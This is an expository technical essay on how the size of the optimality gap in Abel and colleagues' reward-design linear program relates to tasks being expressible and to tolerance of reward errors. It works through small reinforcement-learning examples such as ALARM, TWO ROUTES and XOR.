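# How the size of the optimality gap affects the reliability of constructed reward functions

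## What does the linear program compute, and what is the gap?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A reward function is the rule that sets the reward for each action in each situation. In a board game, the score can serve as the reward. In most other settings somebody has to write the reward function, and that person usually knows roughly which behaviour they want and needs to find rewards that will lead a reward-maximizing agent to it.

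*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an exact problem. In its example, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who responds only to reward. Alice lists the behaviours she would accept, and the problem is to determine whether some reward function makes exactly those behaviours the best ones for Bob, and if so, to find one. The paper's algorithm is built around a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns. Computers can solve such problems efficiently. The algorithm outputs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

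The linear program also computes the optimality gap, the amount by which the acceptable behaviours earn more reward than the best of the others. The gap can be comparable to the rewards themselves or only a few thousandths of their size. The algorithm accepts either, because its final test is only whether the gap is above zero. Abel and colleagues were interested in that yes-or-no question because they wanted to test Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" on simple, exactly defined tasks. The hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward signal, and it fails for some of these tasks.

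### Environments, policies and visits

An environment here consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a start state. Adding a reward function makes it a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward functions considered here are also Markov, so they can depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history.

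A policy assigns one action to each state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| policies, so ten states and four actions give 1,048,576 policies.

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps after the start by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. Every example below uses γ = 0.95. At that value, a reward 14 steps away counts for a little under half as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The start-state value of a policy, written V(π), is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it earns from the start state.

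There is a second way to compute that value. For each state s and action a, add up the discounted probabilities that the agent is in s and takes a at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

This is the expected discounted number of times that the policy uses the pair (s, a). The list of these numbers over all pairs is the policy's visitation vector. Since each use of the pair earns R(s, a), the start-state value is

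V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a)

with the sum running over all pairs, which is the dot product of the visitation vector and the list of rewards. Nothing has happened except a change in the order of adding, from step by step to pair by pair. But it puts everything about the policy and the environment into one vector and everything about the reward into another, and with the first vector in hand the value is linear in the rewards. A linear program can therefore handle it.

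Take an environment with two steps. In the first state the agent chooses a or b, and either choice leads to the second state, where it chooses a or b again. Then the episode ends and no more reward arrives. There are four policies, which one can write aa, ab, ba and bb. Listing the pairs in the order (first, a), (first, b), (second, a), (second, b), their visitation vectors are:

- aa: (1, 0, 0.95, 0)
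- ab: (1, 0, 0, 0.95)
- ba: (0, 1, 0.95, 0)
- bb: (0, 1, 0, 0.95)

The entry 0.95 appears because the second choice comes one step later.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) describes the problem geometrically. Each policy is a point in a space with one axis per state-action pair. The points of deterministic policies are corners (extreme points) of the region that policies can reach. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's value is how far its point lies along that direction. Finding a reward that suits Alice means finding a flat surface (a hyperplane) that contains all the acceptable points and has all the unacceptable points strictly on one side.

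### The algorithm, line by line

The input to Algorithm 1 of Abel and colleagues is an environment and a non-empty set of acceptable policies, which they call a SOAP. A reward function realizes the set if every acceptable policy has the highest possible start-state value and every other policy has a strictly lower one. They also define a looser version, in which the acceptable policies may differ among themselves so long as each beats every unacceptable policy, but they treat the strict version as the standard one. (Two further kinds of task, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories, have similar programs of their own.)

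Line 1 computes the fringe, the set of unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. In the two-step environment with aa as the only acceptable policy, the fringe is ab and ba. The policy bb is also unacceptable, but it is not in the fringe because it differs from aa in both states.

Lines 2 to 5 compute a visitation vector for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy by solving one system of linear equations per policy. In each system, the discounted visits to a state equal γ times the visits that flow in from all states under the policy's actions, plus 1 if it is the start state.

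Lines 6 to 8 add the equality constraints. The unknowns are the rewards, one per pair, which the algorithm collects in a vector X. It uses the first acceptable policy as a reference and requires every other acceptable policy to have the same dot product with X. For example, if Alice accepts both aa and ab, the two actions in the second state must earn the same reward, which is sensible because she does not care which one Bob takes there.

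Lines 9 to 11 write the inequality constraints, one for each fringe policy f, where g is the reference policy:

ρ(f) · X + ε ≤ ρ(g) · X

The single unknown ε is common to all these constraints. Each fringe policy must trail the reference policy by at least ε.

Line 12 uses a solver to find the X and ε that satisfy the constraints and make ε as large as possible. Because every fringe policy's margin must be at least ε, this maximizes the smallest margin. Lines 13 and 14 return the rewards if ε is positive and otherwise return ⊥, meaning "none exists".

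When aa is the only acceptable policy, there are two inequalities. The one for ba requires the reward for a in the first state to exceed the reward for b by at least ε, and the one for ab requires 0.95 times the same difference in the second state to be at least ε. A reward of 1 for a and −1 for b in both states gives margins of 2 and 1.9, so ε is 1.9.

### Why the fringe is enough

Alice wanted her policies to beat all the others, but the program compares them only with their near neighbours. This is enough because of the policy improvement theorem, an old result that *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (Goenka, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) states in a convenient form. Suppose that in some state s, taking action a once and then following the policy π would earn more than following π all along. Then a policy that always takes a in s and otherwise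 copies π is at least as good as π from every state, and strictly better from s. If no state offers such an action, π is optimal from every state.

So we can reach an optimal policy from any policy by changing the action in one state at a time. Each change strictly improves the value of at least one state, so no policy repeats, and the process ends because there are finitely many policies. The start-state value may stay the same at some steps, but it never falls.

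If a reward satisfies the program's constraints with a positive ε, a climb that starts at an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set. The first policy outside the set would differ in one state from the acceptable policy just before it, so it would belong to the fringe. Its start-state value would have to be at least that of the acceptable policy because of the climb, but at least ε lower because of the constraints, which is a contradiction. The policy at the top of the climb is therefore acceptable. Since all acceptable policies have the same start-state value, all of them are optimal.

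The constraints rule out a tie between an acceptable and an unacceptable policy that are both optimal from every state, a case the published proof skips. One can turn any policy that is optimal from every state into any other such policy, one state at a time, without losing value at any step. If one of them were acceptable and another unacceptable, the sequence of policies between them would include a fringe policy with no loss, which the constraints forbid.

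A climb that starts at any unacceptable policy u ends at an acceptable one, and the last policy before it crosses over is a fringe policy f. Value never falls during the climb, so V(u) ≤ V(f) ≤ V(g) − ε for any acceptable policy g. Every unacceptable policy therefore trails the acceptable ones by at least as much as some fringe policy does. Fringe policies are themselves unacceptable, so the smallest margin over the fringe is also the smallest margin over all unacceptable policies, and the program's ε is the true gap. In the two-step environment, the fringe policies trail by 2 and 1.9, and the distant policy bb trails by 3.9.

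The negative answer is also reliable. The program's constraints are a subset of those that define the task, and Abel and colleagues point out that dropping constraints can never rule out a solution. So if the subset allows no positive margin, the full set does not either.

With one acceptable policy, ten states and four actions, the full list has 1,048,575 comparisons, while the fringe has 30 (ten states times three alternative actions). In their proof, Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, which leaves out the number of states. The correct bound is |S| · (|A| − 1) for each acceptable policy. The algorithm still runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input includes Alice's list of acceptable policies, which may itself be very long.

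Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) found the same shortcut independently while studying attacks. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, they study an adversary who alters the rewards or transition probabilities so that a victim adopts a policy of the adversary's choosing, with every other policy worse by a set margin. They prove that if the target policy beats every policy that differs from it in one state by this margin, it beats all other policies by at least the same margin. That paper covers agents that maximize average reward, and an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), covers discounted reward. Their proof assumes a single target policy and an environment in which every policy visits every state. It also proceeds slightly differently. If a policy differs from the target in k states, switching to the target's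 action in at least one of them does not make the policy worse, and after k − 1 such switches the policy differs from the target in only one state.

### Why the rewards need limits

Line 12, as printed, is flawed because the constraints don't limit the size of the rewards. If some X satisfies them with a margin of ε, then 2X satisfies them with a margin of 2ε, since both sides of every constraint double. In the two-step environment, rewards of ±1 give a margin of 1.9 and rewards of ±1,000 give 1,900. There is therefore no largest ε, and a solver will report that the program is unbounded.

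If no reward realizes the set, the largest possible margin is 0, which all-zero rewards achieve. The program as printed therefore has only two possible outcomes, 0 and infinity. It can still be used to settle the yes-or-no question, since "unbounded" can stand for "yes", and the theorems about which tasks a reward can express still hold. But the size of ε is not meaningful unless the rewards have a fixed scale.

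There are two ways to fix the scale of the rewards. One is to require a particular margin and let the rewards be as large as necessary. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, model an attacker who chooses the margin in advance and then searches for the smallest change to the original rewards that achieves it. The other is to limit the rewards and maximize the margin. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed a related program that does this in 2000, for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring rewards from observed behaviour. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, present that program with every reward between −r and r so that the objective stays bounded. They note that any positive r works, and they use 100 in their gridworld example.

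From here on, every reward lies between −1 and 1. This adds two linear constraints per reward, so the problem remains a linear program, and the fringe argument is untouched because it holds for each reward function separately. (Restricting rewards to a finite list of values, such as 0 and 1, would be another matter. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the design problem with that restriction is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist.)

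Under this convention, the start-state gap of a realizing reward is the start-state value of the acceptable policies minus that of the best unacceptable one. The bounded program finds the reward with the largest gap. At γ = 0.95, all start-state values lie between −20 and 20, so no gap can exceed 40. The gap is exactly 40 in a single-state environment where the right action always gives a reward of 1 and the wrong action always gives −1.

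The gap and the linear program cover only deterministic policies. A stochastic policy that takes an unacceptable action one time in a hundred can have a return much less than ε below optimal.

### Start-state gap and action gap

In reinforcement learning, "gap" can also mean the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and next-best actions in a given state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. It concerns a single decision, whereas the start-state gap concerns a whole policy evaluated from the start state, and the two can differ by a factor of hundreds.

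An identity in Rakhsha and colleagues connects them. Let π be a policy, and let π′ be the policy that takes action a in state s and otherwise copies π. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking a once in s and following π from then on. Write d(s) for the expected discounted number of visits that π′ makes to s. Then

V(π) − V(π′) = d(s) × [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the agent follows π′ for the first t steps and π from then on. Raising t by one changes its behaviour only if it is in s at step t, where it now takes a before going back to π. The expected loss from that change, discounted to the start, is the bracketed term times γ to the power t times the probability of being in s at step t. Summing these losses over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the bracketed term times d(s), because the discounted probabilities sum to d(s). Rakhsha and colleagues obtain the identity from a more general lemma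 of Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, which compares any two policies. They also multiply values and visits by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.95 their margins are one twentieth of the ones here.

If π is the only acceptable policy and is optimal from every state, the smallest bracket in a state is that state's action gap. The start-state gap is then the smallest product of visits and bracket over all states and all rejected actions. In the two-step environment, the products are 1 × 2 = 2 and 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the smaller one is the gap that the program found. If the deviating policy never visits a state, the product there is 0, however bad the action would be. Rakhsha and colleagues assume this case does not occur.

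The identity counts visits under the deviating policy, and this can matter a good deal. For example, suppose an agent at a door can leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives a reward of −1 and keeps it where it is. An agent that leaves at once visits the state once and gets a return of 1. One that waits forever makes 20 discounted visits and gets a return of −20, so the start-state gap is 21. The action gap is only 1.05, because leaving now is worth 1 and waiting one step before leaving is worth −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. Multiplying the action gap by the 20 visits gives the start-state gap of 21. The start-state gap is larger here because waiting returns the agent to the same state, where it makes the same mistake again.

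The Ng–Russell program works with action gaps. In the version of Zhu and colleagues, its objective sums, over all states, the difference in value (up to a factor of γ) between the expert's action and the best alternative, then subtracts a penalty on the size of the rewards. It has no start state, so a state the agent almost never reaches counts as much as one it passes through every time. The program of Abel and colleagues instead weights each decision by how often it comes up from the start state, so "maximizing the margin" may mean quite different things in the two programs.

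### Two environments with the same gap

Two small environments show how much the two kinds of gap can differ. Both have a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest possible start-state gap of 0.0095.

In ALARM, the agent has only one action in the start state. It leads to an alarm state with probability 0.005 and otherwise ends the episode. In the alarm state, the agent can stop or continue, and either action ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to stop. Rewards can depend on the action, so stopping and continuing can earn different amounts.

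The two policies, one acceptable and one on the fringe, both use the start state's action once, so its reward cancels out of the comparison. The discounted number of visits to the alarm state is 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00475 under either policy. The gap is therefore 0.00475 times the difference between the reward for stopping and the reward for continuing. That difference is largest when the reward is 1 for stopping and −1 for continuing, which gives a gap of 0.00475 × 2 = 0.0095. To get a gap of 1, a designer would have to set the two rewards about 210 apart.

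In TWO ROUTES, the agent chooses at the start between route A, which the designer intends, and route B. Route A succeeds with probability 0.505 and route B with probability 0.500. The outcome arrives one step later and the episode ends. Here the designer can reward only the outcomes, success or failure, and not the choice of route. Write x for the reward for success and y for the reward for failure. The two values are

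V(A) = 0.95 × (0.505x + 0.495y)

V(B) = 0.95 × (0.500x + 0.500y)

and their difference is 0.95 × 0.005 × (x − y). With x = 1 and y = −1 it comes to 0.0095 again, with route A worth 0.0095 and route B worth nothing. The restriction to outcomes is what keeps the gap so small. If the designer could also pay 1 for choosing A and −1 for choosing B, the gap would be 2.0095.

The identity splits the shared 0.0095 in two quite different ways:

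| | ALARM | TWO ROUTES |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits to the state where the agent decides | 0.00475 | 1 |
| Action gap in that state | 2 | 0.0095 |
| Largest start-state gap | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |

The linear program returns the same ε for both cases, but they are very different for an agent. In ALARM the decision almost never comes up, but an agent that reaches the alarm state compares a reward of 1 with a reward of −1, the largest difference the reward limits allow. In TWO ROUTES the decision comes up in every episode. Each outcome gives a reward of either 1 or −1, and the better choice's average reward is 0.0095 higher.

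## Why is the largest possible gap sometimes tiny?

In both ALARM and TWO ROUTES, the largest possible gap is 0.0095, even though rewards can range from −1 to 1. The environment and the choice of acceptable policies determine this maximum, and linear programming gives an exact formula for it. When there is one acceptable policy, the maximum equals the distance from its visitation vector to the nearest vector that the unacceptable policies can produce, alone or in a mixture.

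### The gap as a distance

Let g be the acceptable policy and u₁, …, uₙ the unacceptable ones. Under a reward R, the gap is the smallest of the n margins R · (ρ(g) − ρ(uᵢ)). Now take any weights λ₁, …, λₙ that are at least zero and add up to 1. The smallest of n numbers is never larger than their weighted average, so

gap ≤ Σ λᵢ R · (ρ(g) − ρ(uᵢ)) = R · (ρ(g) − m), where m = Σ λᵢ ρ(uᵢ)

Since every reward lies between −1 and 1, the dot product on the right is at most the L1 distance between ρ(g) and m, written ‖ρ(g) − m‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ρ(g) − m. So each mixture m gives an upper bound on the gap that holds for every permitted reward.

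Every linear program that maximizes something has a partner, called its dual, that minimizes something else. Here the dual looks for the lowest of these ceilings, with the weights λᵢ as its unknowns. The strong duality theorem says that the two programs have the same optimal value whenever that value is finite, which the reward limits guarantee. Therefore

largest gap = the minimum of ‖ρ(g) − m‖₁ over all mixtures m of the unacceptable policies

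An agent following a mixture of policies picks one at random at the start, choosing policy i with probability λᵢ, and follows it throughout. Its expected visits to each state-action pair are therefore the weighted average of the policies' expected visits. The largest possible gap is tiny when some mixture of unacceptable policies has almost exactly the same expected visits to every state-action pair as the acceptable policy.

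In the two-step environment where aa is the only acceptable policy, ab is at distance 1.9 from it and ba is at distance 2. An even mixture of the two is at distance 1.95, and adding bb increases the distance. The minimum is therefore 1.9, which matches the gap found by the linear program. Algorithm 1 finds the true gap using constraints only for fringe policies, so the nearest mixture can always consist of fringe policies alone.

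The same equality holds for other measures of distance. *Smoothing Algorithms for Computing the Projection onto a Minkowski Sum* (2018) gives the general theorem that the distance from a point to a closed convex set equals the largest margin by which a linear function of limited size can separate them. The limit on the function depends on the distance used, so L1 distance requires a limit on each separate reward and Euclidean distance requires one on the Euclidean length of the whole reward vector.

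*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the Euclidean version to imitate an expert. The algorithm repeatedly finds the reward that best separates the expert from the policies found so far, then adds a policy that is optimal for that reward. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance. The algorithm aims for a small margin because that means a mixture of the policies it has found performs almost as well as the expert. Alice wants a large margin, but if a mixture of policies she rejects can closely imitate the one she wants, no reward within the limits can give her policy a large margin over all of them.

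### Several acceptable policies

With several acceptable policies, the program also requires all of them to have equal value. Each of these equations adds an unknown to the dual, and because an equation binds in both directions, that unknown may be negative. The formula becomes

largest gap = the minimum of ‖a − m‖₁, where a = Σ αₖ ρ(gₖ) and the αₖ add up to 1

As before, m is a mixture of unacceptable policies with nonnegative weights. But the αₖ may be negative or greater than 1, so a can lie anywhere on the line through two acceptable points, or on the plane through three.

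This can matter a great deal. Suppose that Alice accepts everything in the two-step environment except bb. Then

ρ(ab) + ρ(ba) − ρ(aa) = (0, 1, 0, 0.95) = ρ(bb)

The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, so bb lies on the plane through the three acceptable policies. Any reward that gives those three policies the same value also gives that value to bb, so the gap is zero.

The looser version of the task lets acceptable policies differ in value. Only ordinary mixtures are then allowed on both sides, and the distance is 1.9. Rewards of 1 for a and −1 for b achieve this gap, making aa worth 1.95, ab 0.05, ba −0.05 and bb −1.95. Abel and colleagues use a task of this kind to prove that the two versions differ. If Bob must be exactly indifferent among the acceptable policies, the largest gap Alice can achieve may be zero.

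### Decisions that seldom come up

ALARM has only one unacceptable policy, so there are no mixtures to consider, and the gap of 0.0095 is the distance between two visitation vectors. If the alarm goes off with probability p, the largest gap is 2 × 0.95p = 1.9p.

At p = 0, the two policies have the same visitation vector, so the gap is zero under every reward. Abel and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent never reaches the second state. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in that state. Their algorithm reports that no reward exists, because the policies share a visitation vector and its dot product with the rewards can't be larger than itself.

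*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes exactly when such ties arise. A visitation vector determines what a policy does in every state it visits, but not what it would do elsewhere. So a tie arises if the acceptable policy never visits some state, even when other policies do. For example, Alice may want a robot to take the front door, and to climb back out if it ever finds itself in the cellar. A robot that always takes the front door never enters the cellar, so its start-state value does not depend on whether it would follow the second instruction.

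This makes the algorithm awkward to use on larger problems. In a ten-by-ten grid without random slips, a shortest path from one corner to the opposite one passes through 19 cells and misses 81. If Alice lists a single policy that follows this path, the algorithm returns "none exists". To get a reward for the path, she has to list all 4⁸¹ (about 6 × 10⁴⁸) policies that follow it, because a policy can take any of four actions in each of the other 81 cells.

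Random slips remove the exact ties but can leave very small gaps. A state's arrival weight is the probability that the acceptable policy ever reaches it, with a first arrival at step t weighted by γᵗ. A policy that deviates only in that state behaves identically until the first arrival, and from then on no two policies can differ in value by more than 40. The largest gap is therefore at most 40 times the smallest arrival weight among states that offer a choice. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching one of these states, the gap cannot exceed 0.00004.

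The largest possible gap also has a lower bound. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a reward of 0 for every approved action and −1 for every other action, so the acceptable policy has value 0. A policy that deviates in one state loses 1 on each visit there, so it loses at least that state's arrival weight. The largest gap is therefore between 1 and 40 times the smallest arrival weight. In ALARM it is twice that weight.

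If Alice accepts a single policy and can reward actions directly, the largest possible gap is tiny only when that policy reaches some decision rarely or late. Any other tiny gap must come from a restriction on what she can reward.

### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

TWO ROUTES has such a restriction, so the relevant distance is between the two routes' visits to the two outcomes. The visits are (0.47975, 0.47025) for route A and (0.475, 0.475) for route B, a distance of 0.0095.

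*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) proves the corresponding statement for any list of features, which are quantities the reward may depend on. It considers rewards that are weighted sums of features, with every weight between −1 and 1. The largest difference in expected total reward between two policies is then the L1 distance between their expected feature totals. Giving each feature a weight of 1 or −1, according to the sign of the difference in that feature's total, achieves this maximum.

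If the reward also depends on the choice of route, two more entries count towards the distance between the policies. Policy A uses "choose A" once and never uses "choose B", and policy B does the reverse, which adds 2 to the distance and so to the gap. But the designer then has to know in advance that A is the better route, whereas a reward for success lets the agent find that out.

When rewards are restricted, mixtures of other routes can also limit the gap. For example, one route might always succeed, another always fail, and the intended one succeed half the time. The intended route is at distance 0.95 from each of the others, but its outcomes are exactly those of an even mixture of the two, so the largest possible gap is zero. If success earns x and failure earns y, the intended route earns the average of x and y before discounting, which cannot exceed both.

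Such restrictions arise in some applications. Wu and colleagues consider the defender of a computer network who influences an attacker by placing decoys. The defender can add reward only at certain states, cannot subtract it, and has a fixed budget. They show that, under these conditions, the defender may be unable to make the desired response the attacker's unique best one.

### Distant payoffs

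Suppose that the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, and that somewhere along the way the road forks. One branch is two steps longer than the other. The two policies are worth 0.95¹⁰⁰ and 0.95¹⁰², and the difference is

0.95¹⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.0059 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.0006

The largest possible gap is small here because the payoff is so far away that it has lost more than 99 percent of its value, and a two-step delay removes only about a tenth of what remains. The position of the fork doesn't matter, since only the arrival time affects the return.

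Raising the discount factor widens the gap only up to a point. At γ = 0.99, the same delay lowers the return by about 0.0073, roughly twelve times as much. At γ = 0.999, the loss falls back to 0.0018, because with so little discounting the delay barely reduces the reward's value. For this distance and this delay, 0.99 is close to the best possible value.

Rewarding actions would help if the fork were near the start, where its arrival weight is close to 1. If the agent reaches the fork only after 100 steps, the arrival weight is 0.0059, so no reward within the limits can produce a gap above 0.24.

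Discounting affects the size of the gap but not whether one exists. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if some reward makes a set of policies optimal at one discount rate, then some reward does so at every other rate. A designer who checks only whether such a reward exists will therefore not find out that the payoff is too far away for the gap to be large.

### A task with no gap at all

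Now suppose that in the two-step environment Alice wants Bob to use each action exactly once. She accepts ab and ba and rejects aa and bb. Abel and colleagues call this the XOR task, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Adding up the visitation vectors gives

ρ(ab) + ρ(ba) = (1, 1, 0.95, 0.95) = ρ(aa) + ρ(bb)

An even mixture of the acceptable policies, ab and ba, has the same expected visits as an even mixture of the unacceptable ones, aa and bb, so the distance between the two sides is zero. Equal visits also mean that V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb) under every reward. If ab and ba both have the highest possible value, then aa and bb must have it too.

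Abel and colleagues show that the XOR task is inexpressible for every transition function and every discount factor. A Markov reward cannot make the right action in one state depend on which of two optimal actions the agent takes in another. If both actions are optimal in both states, all four combinations are optimal.

Skalse and Abate turn this into a general test. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it contains exactly the policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. They apply the test to the task "always go in the same direction", which Abel and colleagues also use. On a three-by-three grid, Alice accepts four policies: always up, always down, always left and always right. A reward that makes all four optimal must make every direction optimal in every cell, so all 4⁹ = 262,144 policies are optimal.

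The test requires policies to be optimal from every state, so it can be too strict when Alice judges policies only from the start state. Suppose the agent's first action leads to one of two rooms. Alice may accept either room, insist on the right action in the room the agent enters, and not care what the policy would do in the other. Her set of acceptable policies fails the test, but a reward function can realize it.

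When every policy visits every state, the two standards agree. A set that fails the test then has a gap of zero, while for a set that passes, the reward of 0 and −1 guarantees a gap at least as large as the smallest arrival weight under any acceptable policy. With rewards on actions, no set falls between these two cases, so a tiny gap indicates a decision that comes up rarely or late rather than a task that is "almost XOR".

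### Conditions for existence

Miura gives conditions that apply even when Alice has no opinion about some of the policies. In the looser version of the task, a single reward function must place every acceptable policy at or above some threshold and every unacceptable one below it. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their mixtures. Such a reward function exists if and only if the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet, meaning that the distance between them is above zero. By the duality formula, the strict version is more demanding because the whole line or plane through the acceptable points has to miss the hull of the unacceptable ones.

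Miura also considers rewards with several components, each with its own minimum. A policy passes if its value in every component reaches the minimum. Such a reward exists if and only if no unacceptable point lies in the hull of the acceptable ones, and it needs at most one component per unacceptable policy. Deterministic policies are corner points, so none is a mixture of others. Every set of deterministic policies therefore has such a reward, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy share a visitation vector.

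Miura solves the XOR task with two reward components, and the same method works in the two-step environment. The first component gives a reward of 1 for each use of b and requires a discounted total of at least 0.5. The second gives −1 for each use of b and requires a discounted total of at least −1.5. Together they require the discounted use of b to be between 0.5 and 1.5. It is 0 for aa, 0.95 for ab, 1 for ba and 1.95 for bb, so only ab and ba pass. A single threshold could not do this, because the acceptable policies lie between the unacceptable ones.

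In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a different use of several components, in which each later component only breaks ties left by the earlier ones. They identify a condition under which preferences require two components. Optimal policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, but they do not when components must meet minimum levels.

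Skalse and Abate prove that, outside degenerate cases, no single reward reproduces such a priority ordering over all policies, including stochastic ones. For a finite list of deterministic policies, a designer can imitate the ordering by giving the second component a small enough weight. But any margin that depends on the second component shrinks in proportion to that weight, so this common way of encoding priorities can produce a very small gap.

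Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a more general answer by Bowling and colleagues. In that account, a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies exactly when the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, which concerns shifts in time. Miura suggests that sets of acceptable policies can violate one of the classical axioms, independence. In the XOR task, for example, two lotteries over policies lead to identical expected visits, yet Alice approves of every policy in one and none in the other.

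In an environment with one state, a reward can make any chosen set of actions optimal. Abel and Ho therefore slightly overstate the original negative result when they say informally that every finite environment has some inexpressible set of acceptable policies. Once two states offer a choice, the XOR task gives such a set.

### How common are expressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues estimated by experiment how often a realizing reward exists. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran their algorithm on each set to check for such a reward, under both the strict and the looser version. They varied six factors one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread" of the set (how much its policies differ). By default, the environment had four states,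 three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies.

The share of expressible tasks was below 100 percent in nearly all cases, and clearly higher under the looser version. It fell as the sets grew larger or more spread out. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they used.

Skalse and Abate's test explains these results. Four states and three actions give 81 policies. If every policy visits every state, a pair of policies is expressible under the strict version only when the two differ in a single state. Each policy differs in a single state from 8 of the 80 others, so 10 percent of random pairs qualify. With a fourth action, the figure drops to 12 in 255, or just under 5 percent. Spread has a similar effect, because if two policies differ in k states, any reward that makes both optimal also makes all 2ᵏ combinations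 of them optimal. In the experiment's random environments, some policies may not visit every state, so the measured shares can differ from these figures.

In their experiment, Abel and colleagues count a task as expressible if a reward exists for it, whether the gap is 1.9 or a millionth, and they do not report gap sizes. In an environment with only four states, an agent will often reach every state within a few steps. When it does, the floor set by the arrival weights rules out a tiny gap for any expressible task. Very small gaps are more likely in large environments, where a policy may have thousands of states that it almost never visits.

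## How much error in the rewards or the transition model can a gap absorb?

The linear program assumes exact rewards and transition probabilities, but designers seldom have them. Rounding or a faulty sensor can change the rewards before they reach the agent, and the transition probabilities are usually estimates. Either kind of error can make an unacceptable policy rank first, and the gap alone does not determine how large the error has to be. The four environments compared below all have a gap of 0.0095, but the error needed to reverse the ranking differs between them by a factor of 100 for rewards and 400 for transition probabilities.

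### Errors in the rewards

Suppose that each reward the agent receives differs from the designed one by at most h. Write R for the designed rewards and e for the errors. The acceptable policy g then leads an unacceptable policy u by

R · (ρ(g) − ρ(u)) + e · (ρ(g) − ρ(u))

The first term is the designed margin. The second does the most harm when every error has size h, lowering the reward of each pair that g uses more often and raising the reward of each pair that u uses more often. It then equals −h · ‖ρ(g) − ρ(u)‖₁, so the errors cannot reverse the two policies while

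h < (designed margin) / ‖ρ(g) − ρ(u)‖₁

The reward tolerance is the smallest of these ratios over all unacceptable policies. When g is the only acceptable policy, checking the fringe policies is enough. If each of them still has a lower value than g under the altered rewards, the fringe argument applies to those rewards too, so g still beats every other policy.

A margin cannot exceed the L1 distance between the two visitation vectors, so the tolerance cannot exceed 1. ALARM reaches this maximum with designed rewards of 1 for stopping and −1 for continuing. If errors of 0.9 shrink them to 0.1 and −0.1, stopping is still better, and only an error of 1 produces a tie. Alarms are rare, which shrinks the effect of reward errors as much as it shrinks the gap. TWO ROUTES also has a tolerance of 1, since success stays better than failure until the errors reach 1.

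The figure for TWO ROUTES holds only if the errors are confined to the rewards for the outcomes. Suppose choosing a route also uses a little energy, and the designer left out the penalty for this. The distance between the policies then includes the choice of route, so it rises to 2.0095 and the tolerance falls to about 0.005. An omitted penalty of 0.01 on route A is enough to make route B the better choice.

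Even when errors affect only the rewards that the designer can set, the designer may have to choose a reward that compromises between several rivals. In a third environment, THREE ROUTES, the designer again rewards only outcomes, which are now the north, south and east depots. Route B always ends at the north depot and route C at the south depot. The intended route, A, ends at the north or the south depot with probability 0.4975 each, and at the east depot with probability 0.005. As before, the outcome arrives one step later.

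Raising the reward for the north depot helps route B more than route A, and raising the reward for the south depot helps route C more than A. The designer's best option is to set the rewards to −1 at both depots and 1 at the east depot. Route A then leads B and C by 0.95 × 0.005 × 2 = 0.0095 each, the same gap as before. But the L1 distance from A to either route is about 0.955, so the tolerance is only 0.0095 / 0.955, or about 0.00995. If errors of 0.01 change the north, south and east rewards to −0.99, −1.01 and 0.99, route B wins.

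The duality result explains the difference. The largest possible gap is the distance from the acceptable policy to the nearest mixture of unacceptable ones, and every policy with positive weight in that mixture has a value lower than the acceptable policy's by exactly the gap. In ALARM and TWO ROUTES, the mixture consists of a single policy, so the gap equals the distance to that policy. In THREE ROUTES, an even mixture of B and C lies 0.0095 from A, but B and C are a hundred times farther away. A small gap indicates fragility to reward errors only when the policies in the nearest mixture are much farther from the acceptable policy than the mixture is.

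A designer who worries mainly about reward errors can maximize the tolerance directly. The constraint for each fringe policy f becomes

ρ(f) · X + h · ‖ρ(g) − ρ(f)‖₁ ≤ ρ(g) · X

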